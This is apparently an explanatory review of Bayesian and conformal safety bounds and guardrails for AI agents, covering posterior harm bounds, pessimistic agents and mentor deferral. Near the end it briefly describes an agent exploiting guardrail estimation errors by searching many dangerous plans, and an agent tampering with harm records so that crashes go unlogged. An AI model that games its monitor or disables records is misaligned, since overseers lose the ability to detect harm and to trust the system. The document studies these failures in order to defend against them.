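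The first assumption to fail here is that the old records cover what the new policy will do. If the old policy never took the short route, reweighting its records cannot account for crashes on that route. If it took the route once in 1,000 trips, each such trip gets a weight of 900, and a single crash can dominate the estimate. The weights also have to reflect how the old choices were really made. If drivers took the short route only when it looked dry, and the log has no weather data, the estimate will make the route seem safer than it is.

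Long runs make coverage much harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at all its steps. Suppose a run contains 20 choices between two actions, the old policy picks at random, and the new policy picks the first action 90 per cent of the time. A run in which the old policy chose the first action every time has a weight of 1.8^20, or about 127,000, and occurs about once in a million runs. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, call this the curse of horizon.

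### Prediction intervals for a single return

Gan and colleagues take a different approach, conformal prediction, which puts an interval around the return of the next run. The basic version starts from any prediction, however poor, and corrects it with a separate set of calibration runs:

1. For each calibration run, record the distance between the predicted and the actual return.
2. Sort the n distances and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
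3. For a new run, report the prediction plus or minus that distance.

If the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the interval contains the new return with probability at least 1 − δ. The method does not require a lower limit on the return or any assumption about the shape of the return distribution.

That is possible because the interval does not limit how far outside it a return can fall. Suppose the model predicts 8 for every trip on the short route, and 20 of 1,000 calibration trips crashed. The distance is 2 for an ordinary trip and 98 for a crash. At δ = 0.05 the method takes the 951st smallest distance, which is 2, so the interval runs from 6 to 10 and contains 98 per cent of returns but none of the crashes. At δ = 0.01 it runs from −90 to 106. Like VaR, the interval does not account for disasters that are rarer than its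 error rate.

The interval's coverage is also an average over all conditions. If the crashes all happen on icy days, the interval from 6 to 10 is right on every dry day and wrong on one icy trip in five. A driver who relied on the 98 per cent figure on an icy morning would badly underestimate the chance that the interval is wrong.

The method is harder to apply in reinforcement learning because the full return of an endless run can never be observed, successive states in a run depend on each other, and a new policy visits different states from the old one. To handle the first problem, Gan and colleagues add up k observed rewards and draw the rest of the return from a learned distribution. For the other two, they draw calibration points at random from different runs and times, favouring states similar to those in which the operator will use the prediction. Using short fragments avoids the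 enormous weights that whole runs require. In their experiments, which included Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, their intervals contained the true return much more reliably than intervals read directly from a learned distribution.

Their guarantee is weaker than the basic one because it is asymptotic, holding only as the data grow without limit, and because it loosens with errors in the weights and in the learned distribution. Observing k rewards multiplies an error in the learned part by γ^k, so at γ = 0.99 and k = 10, about 90 per cent of that error remains. Prasad's audits found many false tails in such distributions, so a longer fragment is safer wherever the records allow it.

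Even with perfect calibration, the interval is reliable only if the next run comes from the same environment as the old ones. If the operator calibrates on new tyres and then fits worn ones, the old distances no longer describe the errors to expect, and the interval will stay just as narrow until someone records new runs and recalibrates.

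## Bounds on harm from a posterior over theories

Counting recorded runs can bound the average risk of a finished policy, but an agent about to act needs a bound for a particular action, perhaps in a situation that no recorded run contains. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) derives such bounds from a posterior over theories. Each theory assigns a probability of harm to the proposed action. One theory is true, but the agent does not know which. Before each action, a guardrail computes an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory and rejects the action if the limit is above a chosen threshold.

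### How an average outvotes the truth

Suppose an operator has three theories about a road, with crash rates of 0, 0.02 and 0.2 per drive, and then records 50 drives without a crash. Bayes' rule gives these posteriors:

| Crash rate | Prior | Probability of 50 clean drives | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.965 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.364 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.000014 | 0.00000015 |

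The probability of a crash on the next drive, averaged over the theories, is about 0.035 × 0.02 = 0.0007. A guardrail that compares this average with a threshold of 0.01 allows the drive. If the 2 per cent theory is true, the real probability is 0.02, which is nearly 30 times the average and twice the threshold.

The average is still a sensible forecast, because if the priors match how common each kind of road is, roads with this record will have an average crash rate of 0.0007. But a guardrail for one road has to work on that road, where the harmless theory gets more weight than the correct one.

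### Independent data

For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under it. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. They prove that, from some point on, this is at least as high as the true probability:

1. With enough independent data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other.
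2. The selected theory's product is at least as high as the true theory's.
3. If the selected theory is a different one, it has a lower posterior, so it can reach that product only with a higher probability of harm.

Before the first drive, the 20 per cent theory has the highest product, 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. After 50 clean drives, the 2 per cent theory has the highest product, so the guardrail uses 0.02.

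The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so an operator cannot tell whether the bound already holds. The rule may also stay too cautious forever. The harmless theory always has a product of 0, so the guardrail would still use 0.02 after a million clean drives.

### Why the true theory keeps some of its weight

An agent's observations usually depend on each other, because its actions affect what it sees next and because conditions such as ice persist. The true theory may then never have the highest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall very far below its prior.

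The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior. Suppose the 2 per cent theory is true. Its inverse posterior starts at 1/0.09 = 11.11. One clean drive raises it to 11.295, while a crash lowers it to 2.111. Weighted by their true probabilities, these give

0.98 × 11.295 + 0.02 × 2.111 = 11.11,

the same as before the drive.

Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse of the true theory's posterior by the observation's probability averaged over all theories, divided by its probability under the true theory. When we average over observations, weighting each by its true probability, the true probabilities cancel. The remaining average probabilities sum to at most 1, so the inverse posterior does not grow on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

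By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. The same limit applies to a share price that does not grow on average. If the price were more likely than that to rise k-fold, an investor could make a profit on average by buying at the start and selling after the rise, which is impossible without average growth.

Setting k = 1/δ gives the main result, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For a prior of 0.09 and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.0045. The bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check the posterior after every drive without fixing the number of drives in advance. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the same argument to build sets of parameter values that stay valid no matter when sampling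 stops.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that no better floor holds in general. Suppose a particular first observation has probability 0.05 under the true theory and 1 under its rival, and the theories agree about everything afterwards. Five per cent of the time, that observation occurs and the true theory loses most of its weight, which later data never restore.

### The worst plausible theory

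The floor implies that the true probability of harm is at most the highest product of a theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. After 50 clean drives, the bound is 0.0007/0.0045, or about 0.16, while the true probability is 0.02. When the true theory has a small prior, the bound often exceeds 1 and is useless.

A sharper bound uses only plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if

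its posterior ≥ λ × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it).

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had used the same rule in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* to decide which models of a human demonstrator to consider. The set it selects depends on the prior as well as on how well theories fit the data, whereas the credal sets of Löhr and colleagues are formed by comparing fit alone.

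If λ is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. The sum in brackets is never more than 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least λ stays in the set. As long as the true theory is in the set, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper bound on that action's true probability of harm. This holds for every action at every step.

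With λ = 0.01, the set after 50 clean drives contains the harmless theory and the 2 per cent theory, so the bound is 0.02. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 therefore rejects the drive. If the 2 per cent theory is true, the guarantee requires 0.01 < δ × 0.09, so δ must exceed 0.111 and the guarantee holds with probability at most about 89 per cent.

The bound fails when a road has a crash rate of 2 per cent but the first 114 drives are all clean. The 2 per cent theory then drops out, the bound falls to 0, and the guardrail approves every drive until the first crash. On such a road, this start has a probability of 10 per cent, close to the 11 per cent that the theorem allows.

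If the 20 per cent theory is true, λ = 0.01 gives no guarantee, because δ would have to exceed 1. A 95 per cent guarantee requires λ below 0.0005 in that case, and below 0.0045 if the 2 per cent theory is true. The operator does not know which theory is true, so it must choose λ for the least probable theory it wants protection against.

### An exploding slot machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions. Each of the ten actions has ten on/off features that the agent can see. A hidden list marks some features as valuable. An action's reward is the number of valuable features it has, plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and favours actions with a high expected reward.

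If a reward exceeds the mean reward of the best action, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The most rewarding action therefore explodes half the time. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejects all ten actions. The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several thresholds:

- one that knows the true list,
- one that averages over the posterior,
- one that uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm, and
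- one that uses the worst plausible theory.

The guardrail that used the true list prevented all deaths when the threshold was low enough, but at a threshold of 0.1 the death rate was moderately high because small risks per step added up. Mean rewards are whole numbers, so this threshold allows actions whose mean is two below the limit, each with a 2.3 per cent chance of exploding. An agent that takes 25 such actions in a row has a 44 per cent chance of dying.

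A single choice shows how the other guardrails differ. Suppose the explosion limit is 5 and the agent's first candidate action has five features. Averaged over all lists, its chance of exploding is about 0.05, so the averaging guardrail approves it at a threshold of 0.1. Under lists where all five features are valuable, the chance is 0.5. Since all the posteriors are still equal, the product rule picks one of these lists and rejects the action. The product rule's theorem does not strictly apply to this game, because the observations are not independent and different lists can predict the same rewards.

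The guardrail based on the worst plausible theory also rejects the action, as long as λ is small enough to keep a dangerous list in the set. At λ = 0.01, only 100 of the 1,024 equally probable lists start in the set, and an arbitrary tie-break determines which. A 95 per cent guarantee requires λ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the set then starts with every list.

Lowering λ can only add theories to the set the guardrail considers, so after the same observations it rejects at least as many actions. This makes the agent safer but reduces its reward, because the actions most likely to explode also have the highest mean rewards. At very small λ the guardrail may reject every action and end the episode. Some caution can still make up for the reward it loses, because an agent that dies early receives no further reward.

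### If the true theory is missing

All these guarantees require the true theory to have positive prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that the bound has no fallback if this assumption fails. It also argues that verifying the assumption for a system with open-ended tasks requires verifying that its world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

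The theorem no longer applies when the truth is not among the theories, but the rule may still give a correct bound. Suppose the road's real crash rate is 0.01, which matches none of the operator's theories. With λ = 0.01, the bound is too low only if the first 114 drives are all free of crashes, which has a probability of 32 per cent. After the first crash, every remaining theory predicts a higher crash rate than the real one. If the real rate is 0.5, the bound is always too low, because no theory goes above 0.2. A designer who cannot list the exact truth can still make it less likely that the bound is too low by including theories that predict more harm than the truth.

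The posterior may not reveal that the true theory is missing from those the agent considers. In an example from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, a coin is fair but the agent considers only two biased theories. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, so 20 more heads than tails multiply them by about 3,300. Chance will eventually produce such an excess, and later an equally large excess of tails. The agent will therefore repeatedly become almost certain of one false theory and then of the other.

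In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption as an explicit requirement. They defend it by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which can express every known scientific model. Their prior favours short descriptions.

Such a broad prior is more likely to include the truth, but gives it very little weight. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and a 95 per cent guarantee needs a λ of about 4 × 10⁻³². With that cutoff, the operator would need about 3,500 clean drives, instead of 114, to discard the 2 per cent theory. That is a large number of drives, but it grows only in proportion to the length of the description.

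A badly wrong prior can cause harm even when it includes the true theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares ordinary Bayesian agents with a robust agent that doesn't assign probabilities to whether its world is safe or risky and plans for the worse case. When the Bayesian agents started with the wrong belief that the world was mostly safe, they repeatedly chose a high-reward action with a hidden trap and had high catastrophe rates. In a relatively safe world, the robust agent lost substantially more reward than the Bayesian agents.

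### Theories that no data can rule out

More data eventually eliminates a theory that makes wrong predictions about ordinary drives, but not one that matches the truth on every road so far and predicts disaster on the first trip across a new bridge. The relative weights of the disaster theory and the true theory stay at their prior values until somebody crosses. If λ is small enough to keep the disaster theory in the set, the guardrail will always block the crossing.

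*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a safety result for a pessimistic agent. The agent selects theories from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability reaches β, then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected return across those theories. A mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe, can act in its place.

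Take any event E that has never happened. The proof imagines a theory that is identical to the truth until E happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. The supermartingale argument keeps the true theory's posterior from falling far, and the disaster theory's posterior stays in proportion to it. If β is close enough to 1, the disaster theory remains in the set and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E for the first time is at least

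1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior of the disaster theory.

For w = 0.001, β = 0.9999 gives at least 90 per cent, while β = 0.95 gives no guarantee. The designers need only assume that E is simple enough for the agent's theories to compute. They do not have to describe E or be able to recognise it when it happens. For small priors, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior.

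The mentor keeps the agent from being paralysed. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if a mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads earns twice as much, the agent learns to pick heads more often. These performance results hold only in the long run, and the agent is practical to compute only with very simple sets of theories.

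Language model developers use a safeguard that takes less computation, a penalty for departing from a trusted model's behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty becomes unreliable when the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor.

### Computing the posterior

A computer can calculate an exact posterior over 1,024 theories about a slot machine, but it cannot list all theories about a city's traffic. One of the co-authors introduced the 2024 paper in a forum post with the same title, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent*, and agreed there with the anticipated objection that obtaining the posterior is the hard part. The co-author described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

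The plan is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power, even when data are limited. Safety could then improve as AI systems become more powerful. But more computing power does not change the exact posterior, which for the 2 per cent theory is 0.035 after 50 clean drives. The guardrail also has to search for the worst plausible theory before each action, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect this to be much harder than approximating the posterior.

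They also worry that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimate. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000. If the agent searches through 10,000 dangerous plans with high rewards, about ten will pass, and the agent will choose among those.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using as the guardrail Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but pursues no goals of its own. The paper identifies another numerical problem: the probability of harm given a scenario is undefined if the scenario has a probability of zero. It suggests rejecting any query whose premise is too improbable.

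Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed this proposal at LawZero, Bengio's research organisation. They prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. A predictor is dangerous if it underestimates harm in a coordinated way over many queries. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

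They argue that R is small because serious harm would take a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They have not measured either number. They respond similarly to worries about approximation, arguing that errors alone do not create an incentive for the predictor to steer the world, and that the system can use wide margins or withhold an answer when it is uncertain.

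Their guarantee is weaker than the 2024 bound because it measures danger by the posterior instead of the true theory, and doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. Their guardrail also relies on the posterior's probability of harm, which averages over theories. On the road with 50 clean drives, a perfect predictor would estimate a risk of 0.0007, so the correct minority of theories would again have too little weight to trigger the guardrail unless the designers added a large enough margin.

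### Defining and recording harm

Each theory has to give a probability of harm, so harm needs a precise definition. Harm is easy to define when it means a slot machine exploding, but hard to define for an instruction such as "do not endanger the public". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope to let the system learn a range of formal interpretations of such sentences, but list this as an open problem.

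Even a precise definition of harm may not match the records. Suppose one theory predicts crashes and another predicts entries in the crash log. While the log works, the data fit both equally well. If someone disables the log, the data will favour the theory about entries, and an agent that trusts that theory may regard an unrecorded crash as harmless. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the records as harm too, so that the agent avoids even the first instance of tampering.

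The approach of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues should help here. They store most sources as claims, such as "the log contains the entry 'no crash occurred'", and have the predictor infer separately whether a crash occurred. They have specified what converting sources into claims must achieve, but have not yet supplied a finished method for doing it.

If harm never appears in the data, the bound for dependent data still holds as long as the true theory, including its account of harm, has a positive prior. But the data then cannot rule out a theory that makes the same observable predictions as the true one and predicts more harm, so the guardrail may remain too cautious permanently.

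### Asking for help or doing nothing

Some researchers treat unfamiliarity as the warning sign instead of using a posterior. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that an agent sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. Its agent acts alone if the current state is close to one where a mentor has already given relevant advice, and otherwise asks the mentor for help. The method aims to bring the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run close to the mentor's, which requires more than a low average risk per step.

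When no mentor is available, an agent can abstain from unfamiliar tasks instead. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies such an agent, which starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. If inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, cautious exploration makes the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrink towards zero. However, the bound on total loss grows exponentially with the number of input features, so it is most useful when there are few. Plaut also proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.
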